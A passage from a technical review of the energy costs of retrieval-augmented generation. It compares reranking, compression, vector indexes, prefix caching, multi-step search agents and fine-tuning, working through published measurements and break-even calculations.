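For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first five passages added 57 joules on the main GPU and the next five added 70. The paper attributes this kind of growth to the squared term in attention, but that can explain only part of it, because by the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds only about 6% to the arithmetic at 2,800 tokens. Fixed overhead probably matters more. A very short prompt took 64 milliseconds, far longer than its arithmetic requires, so the first passages partly used capacity that would otherwise be idle.

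The relative increase is so large mainly because the answers were short. An A100 needs at least 10 milliseconds to fetch the model's weights for each new token, so a decode time of 84 milliseconds without passages allows about eight tokens after the first. With ten passages, decode took 204 milliseconds. The paper attributes the longer decode time to the larger cache, but the cache adds only about 2% to the data moved, so the model probably wrote longer answers when it had passages.

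Wang and colleagues found that longer prompts hardly changed the energy used to produce an answer, but their answers were much longer. At their figure of 1.72 joules per generated token, a 200-token answer would add roughly 340 joules with or without retrieval. Adding ten retrieved passages would then raise the main GPU's energy use by about a third instead of fivefold.

The measurements are also limited because they count only GPU power and rely on the A100's intermittent power sensor for questions that took about half a second. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error, but not any consistent bias.

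The experiments used the standard Hugging Face library, which is much less efficient than a production server. A production server would use less energy per answer but might raise retrieval's share of it, because batching saves more energy in decode than in prefill.

The extra energy is worthwhile only if the passages improve the answers. In *RAGMark*, ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, improved with the first few passages and levelled off after three. Going from five passages to ten used 77% more energy for little or no improvement in scores.

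*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a 4-billion-parameter model on an Android device. The search usually found useful passages, but on average they didn't improve the model's answers. They did let the assistant cite its sources, which in medicine may justify the extra energy.

### Cutting the prompt with small models

A reranker is a small model that checks the retrieved passages and keeps the best ones. Unlike embedding search, it processes the question and a passage together, so it can predict more precisely whether the passage helps. This would take far too long for millions of passages but is quick for ten.

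In *RAGMark*, reranking ten passages took about 24 milliseconds but cut the time to the first token from 322 to 165 milliseconds and the main GPU's energy use from 158 to 76 joules. ROUGE scores changed by less than 0.02.

Most of that saving came from giving the language model fewer passages. The reranker probably kept three, because energy use was almost the same whether it started with five passages or ten, and lower than with five passages and no reranker. The figures for zero and five passages suggest that retrieving only three, without reranking, would take roughly 64 joules. Reranking therefore uses less energy than reading all ten passages but more than retrieving only three. It makes sense when the best passages are often among the top ten but not the top three.

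Compression shortens the passages that remain. These tests used LLMLingua-2, which uses a small model to decide which tokens to keep and deletes the rest. Used alone, it reduced the main GPU's energy use from 158 to 86 joules. The savings were smaller with a small language model, because the compressor's work was large in comparison. Another compressor, Selective-Context, took more time to run than it saved.

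Combining the two methods gave the best result, cutting the main GPU's energy to 53 joules. That is 66% less than with ten full passages but still 77% more than without retrieval. The reranker ran first, so the compressor had fewer passages to process. Together, the two GPUs used 68 joules instead of 194. The paper reports answer scores for reranking but only time and resource use for compression, so the 66% saving may have come with lower accuracy.

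The paper also contradicts itself on how long compression alone takes. One section gives 108 milliseconds to the first token, 111 for decode and about 58 for the compressor. The next section gives 179, 131 and 130 for the same three measurements, and lists the lower figures as the times for compression combined with reranking. The higher figures are more plausible, because compression alone used more energy than reranking alone, which took 165 milliseconds to the first token and 128 for decode.

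### Five techniques in a working chatbot

*On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption* (Guo, Gao and Bogner, 2026) tested five ways to save energy in ChatRAG, a chatbot developed by a software consultancy. The test questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of 2,706 questions on varied topics, and the datastore held 501,916 passages of about 320 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B ran on an RTX 4090 GPU with vLLM, while the encoder and the database ran on the CPU.

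The researchers tested the original system and nine variants ten times each. The 100 trials took about 240 hours. They measured the energy used by the CPU, main memory and GPU, and used another language model, DeepSeek-V2, to judge the answers. The original system got 23.75% right. The table gives changes relative to the original system, so a 22% fall in accuracy means a drop from about 24% to 19% of questions. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

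| Change to the system | Energy | Latency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold raised from 0.58 to 0.68 | – | – | – |
| Threshold raised to 0.78 | −20.7% | −24.8% | +1.7% |
| Threshold raised to 0.88 | −51.0% | −42.0% | −71.3% |
| Reranking by shared words (BM25S) | −32.6% | −20.3% | −11.0% |
| Embeddings shortened from 1,024 numbers to 768 | −20.0% | −28.6% | – |
| Embeddings shortened to 384 numbers | −38.1% | −50.7% | +1.7% |
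| Cluster index (IVFFlat) | −59.8% | −77.0% | −32.0% |
| Graph index (HNSW) | −58.6% | −76.3% | −22.0% |
| Prefix caching | – | – | – |

The similarity threshold is the lowest score at which the system accepts a passage. The average score in a sample of 100 questions was 0.78, so a threshold of 0.68 removed few passages. A threshold of 0.78 removed many weak passages, and accuracy rose slightly. At 0.88, the system also discarded passages that the model needed, and the share of correct answers fell to about 7%.

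The BM25S reranker orders passages by the words they share with the question, so it needs no neural network. It saved energy by sending the model fewer passages, but it removed some useful ones. The neural reranker in *RAGMark* had almost no effect on ROUGE scores, although the two studies used different questions and measures of quality.

Guo and colleagues shortened the embeddings by replacing the encoder with smaller versions from the same family, so the saving came from a faster encoder as well as a faster search. Accuracy did not fall, possibly because the system retrieved up to 150 passages per question, which still included most of the useful ones when the ranking was slightly worse.

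Combining the 0.78 threshold with the 384-number embeddings saved 46.7% of the energy without significantly changing accuracy. Independent savings would have totaled about 51%, so the two overlapped slightly. The small gains in accuracy disappeared when the methods were combined. Guo and colleagues suggest that similarity scores are distributed differently with shorter embeddings, so an operator who changes the encoder should also choose a new threshold.

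The experiment measured energy use across more of the machine than *RAGMark* does. With the strictest threshold, and also with the BM25S reranker, the GPU used only 28.3% of the total energy, so a GPU-only measurement would have missed the rest. The experiment had no run without retrieval, so its results are about making a RAG system more efficient and can't establish how much energy retrieval adds.

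### Where the 59% saving from indexing came from

The indexes saved the most energy, but the test didn't isolate the effect of faster search. The original system had no index, so it compared each question with all 501,916 embeddings and could return the full 150 passages. With either index, it returned fewer passages, so some of the saving came from giving the model less to read. This also helps explain the drop in accuracy.

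The default settings of pgvector, the database extension that ran the searches, make this likely. By default, its graph search keeps a list of 40 candidates, so it can't return 150 passages, and its cluster search scans only one cluster. Guo and colleagues did not try other settings, but they note that scanning more clusters could recover some of the lost accuracy.

The breakdown of energy by component also suggests that faster search was only part of the explanation. Without an index, the database used a little over 4% of the energy, so eliminating that use would have saved only about 4% directly. GPU energy also fell, even though the search ran on the CPU. Possible causes are that the model had fewer passages to process and that the GPU spent less time idle waiting for the search.

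Faster search probably saved more than 4%, because a shorter run also reduces the energy that the whole machine uses while waiting. Guo and colleagues report that smaller embeddings halved latency and cut energy by 38%, even though the number of passages stayed at 150. These savings came from a faster encoder, a faster search and less waiting. A faster index that returned the same 150 passages might also save substantial energy, but the experiment can't show how much.

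So the results are poor evidence that indexing must reduce accuracy. At about 80% recall, Liang and colleagues got answers nearly as good as with exact search. A fairer test would adjust each index until it returned 150 passages with high recall, then compare energy use.

### Reusing stored computation

If several questions use the same passage, the model can sometimes reuse its earlier computation instead of processing the passage again. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache of earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server loads the stored cache for those tokens and starts prefill at the first token that differs.

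A server can reuse the stored results for a passage only if everything before it in the prompt is also the same, because those results depend on all the earlier text. Suppose one prompt contains the system's instructions, passage A, passage B and a question. If a second prompt has the same instructions and passages in the same order, the server can reuse everything up to the question. If the second search returns B before A, the server can reuse only the instructions. Putting the question before the passages also prevents the server from reusing the passages' results, unless the questions are identical.

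Guo and colleagues based their test on RAGCache, which stores results in a tree so that prompts with the same opening passages share a branch, but they used the simpler prefix caching built into vLLM. Only about 1.1% of prompt tokens were already in the cache, and energy use did not change significantly.

The main reason was that the questions had little in common. Their average similarity, measured by shared words, was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they rarely led to the same passages. The researchers also cite short prompts as a reason, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because 150 passages of 320 tokens would total 48,000 tokens. Caching could have saved a great deal with prompts anywhere near that length if the passages had repeated.

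Caching is more promising when many people ask about the same manual or news story, or when one person asks several questions about a document. Caching also helps when every prompt begins with the same long instructions.

Storage limits how many passages a system can cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for a 320-token passage takes up about 42 megabytes, compared with little more than a kilobyte for the text. Caching all 501,916 passages in the chatbot's datastore would take 21 terabytes, so it makes sense to cache only those that are retrieved often.

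The timings from *RAGMark* allow a rough estimate of how often a system must reuse a passage for caching to save energy. Going from five passages to ten added 137 milliseconds of prefill for about 1,400 tokens. At the main GPU's average power of about 280 watts, that is 0.027 joules per token, or nearly 9 joules for a 320-token passage. Storing the results for that passage takes about 6 milliwatts, at 0.15 watts per gigabyte of main memory. Caching therefore saves energy if the system reuses the passage more than once every 23 minutes or so. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to copy the results to the GPU. Keeping them in GPU memory would avoid the copying but leave less room for other requests.

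Even with perfect reuse, caching removes only the $aP$ term for reading the prompt. The $cPO$ term remains because the model still has to reread the stored results for every token it writes. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimated the effect for AI agents, whose prompts are long and repeat much of the earlier text. Without caching, an agent's request took 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Caching cut the prefill energy by 93%, but the request still took 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one, and rereading the cache accounted for 86% of what was left.

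## Extra model calls around retrieval

Many RAG systems call a language model several times per question. A model may first decide whether to search and rewrite the question, then rank or summarise the retrieved passages, and an agent may repeat the cycle. Some systems use a language model to build the index. Generating a token usually takes far more energy than processing an input token, so the calls that generate the most text tend to use the most energy.

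Wu, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Addressing the Sustainable AI Trilemma*, measured most of these steps on a desktop machine running Llama-3.1-8B with eight-bit weights. The machine had an NVIDIA RTX 4080 GPU and a 16-core Intel processor. Their figures cover the GPU, read through NVML, and the CPU, read through RAPL.

### Indexes written by a language model

A vector index needs only an encoder, but other kinds need a language model to process every passage. The model picks out important terms for a keyword index, condenses each passage for a summary index, and lists the people, places and things in the text and the relations between them for a graph index. Tang and colleagues describe two elaborate versions. RAPTOR groups similar passages, summarises each group, and repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. GraphRAG builds a graph, finds clusters of closely connected entities and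 summarises each cluster.

Wu and colleagues built four indexes over everyday conversations from the LoCoMo dataset and Wikipedia text from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. They measured energy use but reported retrieval accuracy only as energy divided by accuracy, so the accuracy scores here, out of 100, were calculated by dividing the measured energy by that ratio.

| Index | Conversations: J per stored token | Accuracy | MuSiQue: J per stored token | Accuracy |
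|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.012 | 56 | 0.010 | 77 |
| Keyword | 32.7 | 32 | 24.8 | 38 |
| Summary | 34.0 | 27 | 25.0 | 52 |
| Graph | 36.3 | 35 | 25.9 | 80 |

The indexes written by the language model took roughly 2,500 to 3,100 times as much energy as the vector index. Only the graph index found the right passages more often than the vector index, and only on MuSiQue, where following relations between facts should help most. It did much worse on conversations.

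Generating text accounts for most of the energy. In a separate fit, Wu and colleagues estimate that the model uses about 9.1 joules per generated token on this machine. Storing a 100-token passage at 25 joules per token takes 2,500 joules, enough to generate about 275 tokens. The conversation entries were about half as long, so the energy used to generate text for each entry was divided among fewer stored tokens.

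Building the graph index for the largest MuSiQue sample (203,000 tokens) took about 1.5 kilowatt-hours. At the same rate, a datastore of 10 billion tokens would need about 72 megawatt-hours for a graph index and 27 kilowatt-hours for a vector index. Better hardware helped only a little. On a server with A100 GPUs, the three indexes written by the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 18.7 joules per stored token, and with a 70-billion-parameter model the average rose to 67.5 joules. Some newer designs avoid most of this work. TIGRAG, for example, links words that occur together, so its graph takes little computation to build.

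### Rewriting, ranking and summarising

Wu and colleagues added four steps, one at a time, to a system that retrieved five passages from a vector index. They used the same 8-billion-parameter model for every added step. For the rewriting step, they used HyDE, in which the model writes a short passage that might answer the question and the system searches for text similar to it. The test used 100 questions about conversations, 200 from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and 100 about AI research papers.

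| Added step | Conversations | HotpotQA and MuSiQue | AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| Rewriting the question | 35× | 16× | 12× |
| Reranking the passages | 4.1× | 3.3× | 2.1× |
| Summarising the passages | 17× | 16× | 5.2× |
| All four | 46× | 32× | 15× |

Wu and colleagues divided the energy per answer token by each of three quality scores: relevance to the question, faithfulness to the passages, and word overlap with a reference answer. Each multiple in the table is the geometric mean of the increases in these three ratios. A multiple can therefore rise because the system used more energy, gave a shorter answer or gave a worse one. For rewriting, extra work was probably the main reason, because the time per answer token rose by a similar factor, between 11 and 36.

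The fitted energy equation for this machine makes the size of the increase easier to understand. For $I$ input and $O$ output tokens, the energy in joules is

$$E = 0.043\,I + 9.11\,O + 0.0005\,IO$$

With a 20-token question, five 128-token passages and a 10-token answer, reading and answering take about 123 joules. Having the model first write a 200-token passage for HyDE adds about 1,825 joules, making the total about 16 times as large. The text lengths are assumptions, but the result is close to the published figure for HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

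The paper also reports that a system with all four steps is only 1.0–1.5% efficient. Wu and colleagues measured the full system's energy use on correctly answered questions and compared it with that of an ideal system, in which the search returns exactly the passages needed and the model answers directly. They calculated the ideal system's energy use with the equation for the energy of that answer. No real search is as accurate as the ideal one, so the percentage overstates how much energy better design could save.

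The multiples also depend heavily on the hardware. On the questions about AI papers, all four steps together multiplied energy use by about 15 on the RTX 4080 with five passages and 32 with fifty. On the A100 server, they multiplied the same model's energy use by about 4 and 6.

### Why small helpers can still save energy

The extra models behind these results were very different from the small reranker in *RAGMark*, which halved the main GPU's energy use, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. An extra step saves energy only if it uses less than it saves in the final call. By the equation above, removing one prompt token before a 10-token answer saves about 0.048 joules, while generating one token takes 9.1 joules. To save energy, a summariser of this kind would have to remove more than about 190 tokens for every token it generates, so a 200-token summary would need to replace more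 than about 38,000 tokens of passages.

Reranking with the main model generates few tokens, but the model has to process every passage to rank them, then process the best ones again to answer. It therefore processes more text in total than it would without reranking. A small reranker only computes a score for each passage. By the 2N rule, a 300-million-parameter reranker needs about 1/27 as many FLOPs per token as an 8-billion-parameter model.

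Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, timed reranking and query rewriting in one system. Reranking with a 300-million-parameter model took at most 2% of the total time. Rewriting queries with HyDE took about as long as generating the answer, and these two steps accounted for nearly all of the total time.

Rewriting the query helped in some tests and hurt in others. On FEVER, where the system has to find evidence for or against a claim, it raised the retrieval score from 66.2 to 81.1 out of 100. The score fell from 45.3 to 43.5 on questions about finance, and from 45.8 to 42.8 on a forum about English grammar. Rewriting may have helped on FEVER because claims look less like ordinary questions.

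### How repeated searches add up

An agent that searches several times usually keeps everything it has written and retrieved in its prompt. If the first prompt has $p$ tokens and each search adds $s$, an agent that searches $K$ times and then answers reads a total of

$$(K+1)\,p + s\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Doubling the number of searches eventually quadruples the reading. With prefix caching, the model has to process only the new passages in full.

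In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy per token by fitting measured GPU energy to token counts across many calls made by software-repair agents. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an A100, the estimates were 0.0305 joules for a new input token, 0.00136 for a cached input token and 0.967 for an output token.

As an example, suppose that an agent starts with a 500-token prompt, writes 100 tokens before each search and gets 1,000 tokens of passages back. At the end it writes a 200-token answer. These energy figures cover the model calls but not the searches:

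| Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written | Energy without caching (J) | Energy with caching (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 300 | 354 | 337 |
| 5 | 19,500 | 700 | 1,272 | 864 |
| 10 | 66,000 | 1,200 | 3,173 | 1,556 |
| 20 | 241,500 | 2,200 | 9,493 | 3,053 |

Going from one search to ten multiplies energy use by nine without caching and by less than five with it. With caching, generating text takes most of the energy at every length in the table.

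On a busy server, writing a token can take little more energy than reading one. Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Agents Live?*, found that Qwen2.5-7B on an A100 used about 0.02 to 0.03 joules to read a token at any batch size, and about $3.2/b + 0.02$ joules to write one with $b$ requests in a batch. Writing a token therefore took more than 100 times as much energy as reading one for a single request, but only slightly more in a batch of 256. At that batch size, the ten-search agent would use about 1,650 joules for reading without caching and 39 for writing. The lower energy use of writing also makes rewriting and summarising less wasteful than they were on Wu and colleagues' desktop machine.

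Fortuna and colleagues directly measured energy use over six rounds and found that rereading the history raised it from 67 to 89 joules for Qwen2.5-7B and from 152 to 185 joules for Llama-3.1-8B. They point out that caching may not help when an agent's calls go to different servers, because each server may have to process the history from the start.

### Measurements of search agents

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured agents that answered HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. The agents used either Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 GPU or Llama-3.1-70B on eight. One agent, Reflexion, reviews its failed attempts and tries again, while another, LATS, explores many lines of reasoning in parallel.

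| System | Model | Accuracy | GPU energy per question (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chat reply | 8B | not tested | 0.32 |
| LATS | 8B | 80% | 22.76 |
| Reflexion | 8B | 38% | 41.53 |
| Single chat reply | 70B | not tested | 2.55 |
| LATS | 70B | 82% | 158.48 |
| Reflexion | 70B | 67% | 348.41 |

The agents used 62 to 137 times as much energy as a single chat reply from the same model. These are extreme cases, because Kim and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy and ran one question at a time. The chat replies also came from ordinary conversations, not HotpotQA. ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, took an average of 9.6 seconds per question. At the average power of the other 8-billion-parameter agents, it would use about 0.6 watt-hours per question.

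With LATS, the smaller model came within two points of the larger one's accuracy and used a seventh of the energy, although 50 questions are too few to establish such a small difference. Extra attempts helped less and less. Reflexion took 8.7 more seconds per question to gain four points early on, and 269.5 more seconds per question to make a later gain of the same size.

Waiting for searches also wastes energy. Each call to Wikipedia took about 1.2 seconds, and in the tests with slow tools the GPU was idle for up to 54.5% of the running time. Running many questions at once lets the GPU work during these waits, and it raised ReAct's throughput on HotpotQA from 0.10 to 2.6 questions per second.

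*AgenticRAG* (2026) tested a more modest agent, which searched company documents and made between four and five tool calls per question. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search questions, it used 52,300 tokens per question, compared with 20,400 for a single search, and the share of relevant documents that it ranked first rose from 8.4% to 49.6%. On questions about long financial filings, it used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search, and answered 92% correctly.

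Token totals are a poor substitute for energy measurements. In Cho and colleagues' tests, a multi-agent system used 2.47 million tokens and 25.6 kilojoules per software repair, while a single agent used 2.81 million tokens and 10.3 kilojoules. The multi-agent system generated nearly three times as many tokens, partly because its agents kept searching the same files and copying out what they found. Giving multi-agent systems one search agent that keeps a record of earlier searches and returns file locations instead of copied text cut their energy use by 11–30% without lowering the success rate.

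### Skipping unneeded searches

As with a kNN-LM, a system can save energy by searching only when this is likely to help. Adaptive-RAG, which Tang and colleagues describe, uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several rounds of searching. Other systems prompt the language model to predict whether it can answer correctly without a search, but models predict this poorly.

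Asking the main model whether a question needs a search saves energy only if enough questions don't need one. In the HotpotQA and MuSiQue tests, this step raised Wu and colleagues' energy measure by 17%, which would be about 21 joules in the earlier example. Skipping the search saves about 31 joules of reading passages, so the step breaks even when roughly two thirds of questions need no search, or somewhat fewer if the search itself uses much energy. If skipping the search also avoids a 1,825-joule rewrite, the step breaks even when one question in 90 needs no search.

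A small router uses far less computation to decide whether a question needs retrieval. Ferrazzi and colleagues' router compared each question's embedding with examples of questions that did and did not belong to the system's subject, and it correctly sent 84–95% of the relevant questions to retrieval. An agent that chose when to search did better on finance (98%) and grammar (100%), but searched for only 49% of the FEVER claims that needed it. The paper's scores imply that the agent often failed to search when it should have and seldom searched without need, although Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low figure to unnecessary searches.

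Agents can also search too much. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Allowing up to ten searches raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and the cost per correct response doubled. When the researchers varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches while the cost kept rising.

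This cost measure is based on typical prices, not energy. It counts an input token as a quarter of an output token and each search as 500 output tokens. In Cho and colleagues' measurements on the A100, even a new input token used only about a thirtieth as much energy as an output token.

When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that they could decline to answer, the average cost per correct response fell by 24%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.9%, and the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined rose from 50.2% to 60.2%.

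## Preparing a model for a new domain: datastore, fine-tuning or retraining

Suppose an organisation has 30 million tokens of its own text, such as manuals or case files, and wants a language model to answer questions about it. It can put the text in a datastore, fine-tune an existing model on it, or train a new model from scratch. A datastore takes the least energy to set up but increases the energy used for every answer. Fine-tuning takes more energy at the start and usually less per answer. The better choice depends on how many questions people ask before the text changes and the preparation has to be repeated. It also depends on whether fine-tuning teaches the model what is in the text, which it often fails to do.

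### What each route does with the text

Building a datastore takes one pass over the text and doesn't change any model weights. RAG uses a small encoder for this pass, while a kNN-LM uses the language model itself.

Fine-tuning usually goes through the text several times. For each batch, the model predicts every next token, and the software measures the error, traces it back through the layers and adjusts the weights. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains why the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication to compute its output. In the backward step it needs two, one to pass the error to the previous layer and one to calculate how its own weights should change. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, compared with 2N for running the model.

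Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation and, to a greater extent, memory use. It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices added to them, like the adapters in Parametric RAG. In *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which adapted Llama-3.1-8B to the energy industry, LoRA trained about 10.5 million weights, or 0.13% of the model. Computation falls far less than the number of trained weights, because the error still has to pass back through all the frozen layers and LoRA skips only the multiplication that calculates changes to the frozen weights. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) puts the computation per layer at about two thirds of that for full fine-tuning, or roughly 4N FLOPs per token.

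Training from scratch starts with random weights. Thirty million tokens are far too few for a model to learn a language from, so developers have to add the new text to a general collection of perhaps a trillion tokens.

The table applies these rules to 30 million tokens of new text and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The encoder has 177 million parameters.

| Route | FLOPs | Relative to embedding |
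|---|---|---|
| Embed the text once with the encoder | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Process it once with the language model, for a kNN-LM | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 40 |
| LoRA, one pass | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 79 |
| Full fine-tuning, one pass | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 119 |
| Full fine-tuning, three passes | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 356 |
| Training from scratch on a trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 4 million |

One training pass takes about 119 times as many FLOPs as embedding the same text, however long the text is. The encoder needs 2 × 0.177 = 0.354 billion FLOPs per token, and the training pass needs 6 × 7 = 42 billion. If passages of 1,000 tokens each share 300 with the next, the encoder processes each token 1.43 times on average, and the ratio falls to about 83.

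Training from scratch rarely makes sense for a single domain, so the practical choice is between a datastore and fine-tuning. Scope3's *fine tuning*, a page on how the company estimates emissions, quotes a study of the early language model BERT. The study found that the original training took as much energy as 400 to 45,000 fine-tuning runs, depending on the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

### The break-even volume

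Let $E_{\text{index}}$ be the energy needed to build the datastore and $E_{\text{tune}}$ the energy needed for fine-tuning. An answer takes $e_R$ with retrieval and $e_T$ from the fine-tuned model without it. After $Q$ answers, the two systems have used

$$E_{\text{index}} + Q\,e_R \quad \text{and} \quad E_{\text{tune}} + Q\,e_T$$

Setting these equal gives the break-even volume:

$$Q^{*} = \frac{E_{\text{tune}} - E_{\text{index}}}{e_R - e_T}$$

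Fine-tuning uses less energy than retrieval only if the model answers more than $Q^{*}$ questions. The count restarts whenever the operator has to fine-tune again on new text. A service that answers $q$ questions a day and updates every $U$ days therefore saves energy by fine-tuning only if $q \times U$ exceeds $Q^{*}$. Updating twice as often doubles the number of daily questions needed for fine-tuning to save energy.

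Retrieval also has an advantage when the data changes, because an operator can embed only the new or changed passages and delete the old ones. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot for live events, used RAG partly because its catalogue of events changed between rounds of data collection and fine-tuning would have required retraining each time.

The formula leaves out the power an index draws while idle. That power is small for an index of 30 million tokens, but for a large index on a service with few queries, it would lower the break-even volume.

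### Legal text and the kNN-LM

One of the 2021 tests of the kNN-LM by He and colleagues fits the formula well. They started with a model trained on news and adapted it to legal text using the 19 million training tokens in the English half of Law-MT, a collection of legal translations. In one version they put these tokens in a datastore, and in the other they fine-tuned the model on them.

| Version | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
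|---|---|---|
| News model, unchanged | 106.56 | 27,800 |
| kNN-LM | 12.64 | 1,052 |
| kNN-LM with faster search | 12.29 | 5,708 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.61 | 27,800 |

The faster version skips some lookups, merges similar entries and shortens the vectors. Skipping lookups helped much less on legal text than it had on Wikipedia. He et al. could skip only 10% of them before perplexity rose noticeably, because the news model was so poor at predicting legal language. The best mixing weight for the neighbours was 90%, compared with 25% on Wikipedia.

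The speeds are enough to estimate a break-even volume in machine time. Building the datastore means reading 19 million tokens once, which takes 683 seconds at 27,800 tokens per second. If training takes three times as much work as reading, one training pass takes 2,050 seconds, so the datastore starts 1,367 seconds ahead. The kNN-LM then loses 0.91 milliseconds on every token:

$$Q^{*} = \frac{1{,}367}{1/1{,}052 - 1/27{,}800} \approx 1.5 \text{ million tokens}$$

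That is about 5,000 answers of 300 tokens each. Against the faster kNN-LM, the break-even volume is 9.8 million tokens. With five training passes instead of one, the two break-even volumes rise to 10.5 million and 69 million tokens.

These figures are for machine time, not energy, and training runs on the GPU while the search runs on 32 CPU cores. At the rated powers used earlier for the same hardware, 350 watts for the GPU and 240 for the CPUs, the energy saved by avoiding the search offsets one training pass after about 2.2 million tokens, or 14 million compared with the faster version.

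The calculation also excludes the time needed to build the index. Indexing the 103 million entries for WikiText-103 took two hours. At the same rate, 19 million entries would take about 22 minutes, almost exactly the preparation time the datastore saves. Including indexing would therefore bring the break-even volume in machine time close to zero for a single training pass.

A larger language model would instead shift the balance toward the datastore. Each training pass would take longer, but a search would take about the same time if the vectors stayed the same length. With a model ten times as slow to train and run, the search time saved would match the time spent on one training pass after about 15 million tokens instead of 1.5 million.

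### How much energy fine-tuning takes

Few studies of fine-tuning measure its energy use. Those that do consistently show that it takes much less energy than the original training, according to the review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reports the energy used to fine-tune all the weights of three OLMo-2 models on one H100 GPU until validation error stopped falling. The totals were 7.0 kilowatt-hours for the model with 1 billion parameters, 19.5 for 7 billion and 34.6 for 13 billion. These include data preparation and evaluation, but training used at least 90% of the energy in each case. Lambert and Luccioni took GPU energy from NVML and estimated CPU energy. The training data covered general instructions, mathematics and coding rather than a body of new facts, though the choice of dataset made little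 difference to the energy used.

The published energy per token, 2.34 joules for the 7-billion-parameter model, implies about 30 million tokens. *LLM-PowerTrace* gives a much lower figure. Its researchers recorded the power of each GPU every tenth of a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs. For QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits, they fitted this relation on H200 GPUs, with $N$ in billions of parameters and the result in joules per training token:

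$$e_{\text{token}} = 0.115 + 0.0216\,N$$

A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 0.27 joules per token, roughly a ninth of Lambert and Luccioni's figure. The fine-tuning method doesn't explain the gap. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, QLoRA used more energy than ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning because it ran more slowly.

More likely, the H100 runs were inefficient or went through the text several times. Lambert and Luccioni assume the GPU draws 0.65 kilowatts, which implies that training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 28 hours. If the run processed only 30 million tokens in that time, it used about 1% of the H100's peak computing speed. Their total is still realistic for one complete job, but the QLoRA relation is better for estimating an efficient single pass.

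Hardware can affect energy use as much as the choice of method does. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) ran the same jobs on three kinds of GPU, with two small models of 135 and 360 million parameters. In federated training, several machines train on their own data and then combine their updates. At the longest training setting, the jobs used more than 6.9 kilowatt-hours on A40 GPUs and less than 1.5 on A100s. The host machines also differed, so the GPUs may not account for the whole gap.

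Building a vector index takes much less energy than fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues measured 0.012 joules per stored token on their desktop machine, so indexing 30 million tokens would take 0.1 kilowatt-hours. Fine-tuning takes 0.27 to 2.34 joules per token, about 22 to 195 times as much. The ratio of 119 calculated from FLOPs falls within that range.

### How many questions repay fine-tuning

In the *RAGMark* tests, adding five passages raised the energy used by both GPUs by 68 joules per question. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so each kilowatt-hour of fine-tuning equals the energy that the passages add over about 53,000 questions. The table subtracts 0.1 kilowatt-hours for building the index.

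| Fine-tuning job | Energy (kWh) | Break-even volume (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, QLoRA, one pass over 30 million tokens | 2.4 | 122,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, all weights | 19.5 | 1.03 million |
| The same model, with training answers written by a larger model | 28.3 | 1.49 million |
| All runs in a legal project | 61.6 | 3.26 million |

The third row matters because an organisation with a collection of documents rarely has thousands of questions and answers to go with them. A language model usually has to write them. In Lambert and Luccioni's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model used 10.6 kilowatt-hours to answer about 7,000 prompts. Training on its answers stopped slightly sooner, but total energy use still rose by 45%. The operator can reuse the answers to train several models, which spreads the energy used to generate them over all of those models.

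The last row includes several models and experiments. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training models that score other models' legal answers. Its energy estimate is 88 hours on an H100 multiplied by the GPU's peak power of 700 watts, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower. Such projects usually need more than one run, and $E_{\text{tune}}$ should include the extra runs.

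How often the text changes makes a large difference. These are the questions per day above which fine-tuning uses less energy, if each update requires the whole job again:

| Time between updates | 2.4 kWh job | 19.5 kWh job |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 122,000 | 1.03 million |
| One week | 17,000 | 147,000 |
| 30 days | 4,100 | 34,000 |
| One year | 330 | 2,800 |

Fine-tuning could therefore be justified at modest traffic for a company handbook that changes once a year, while a news service with daily updates would need a very large audience to justify it.

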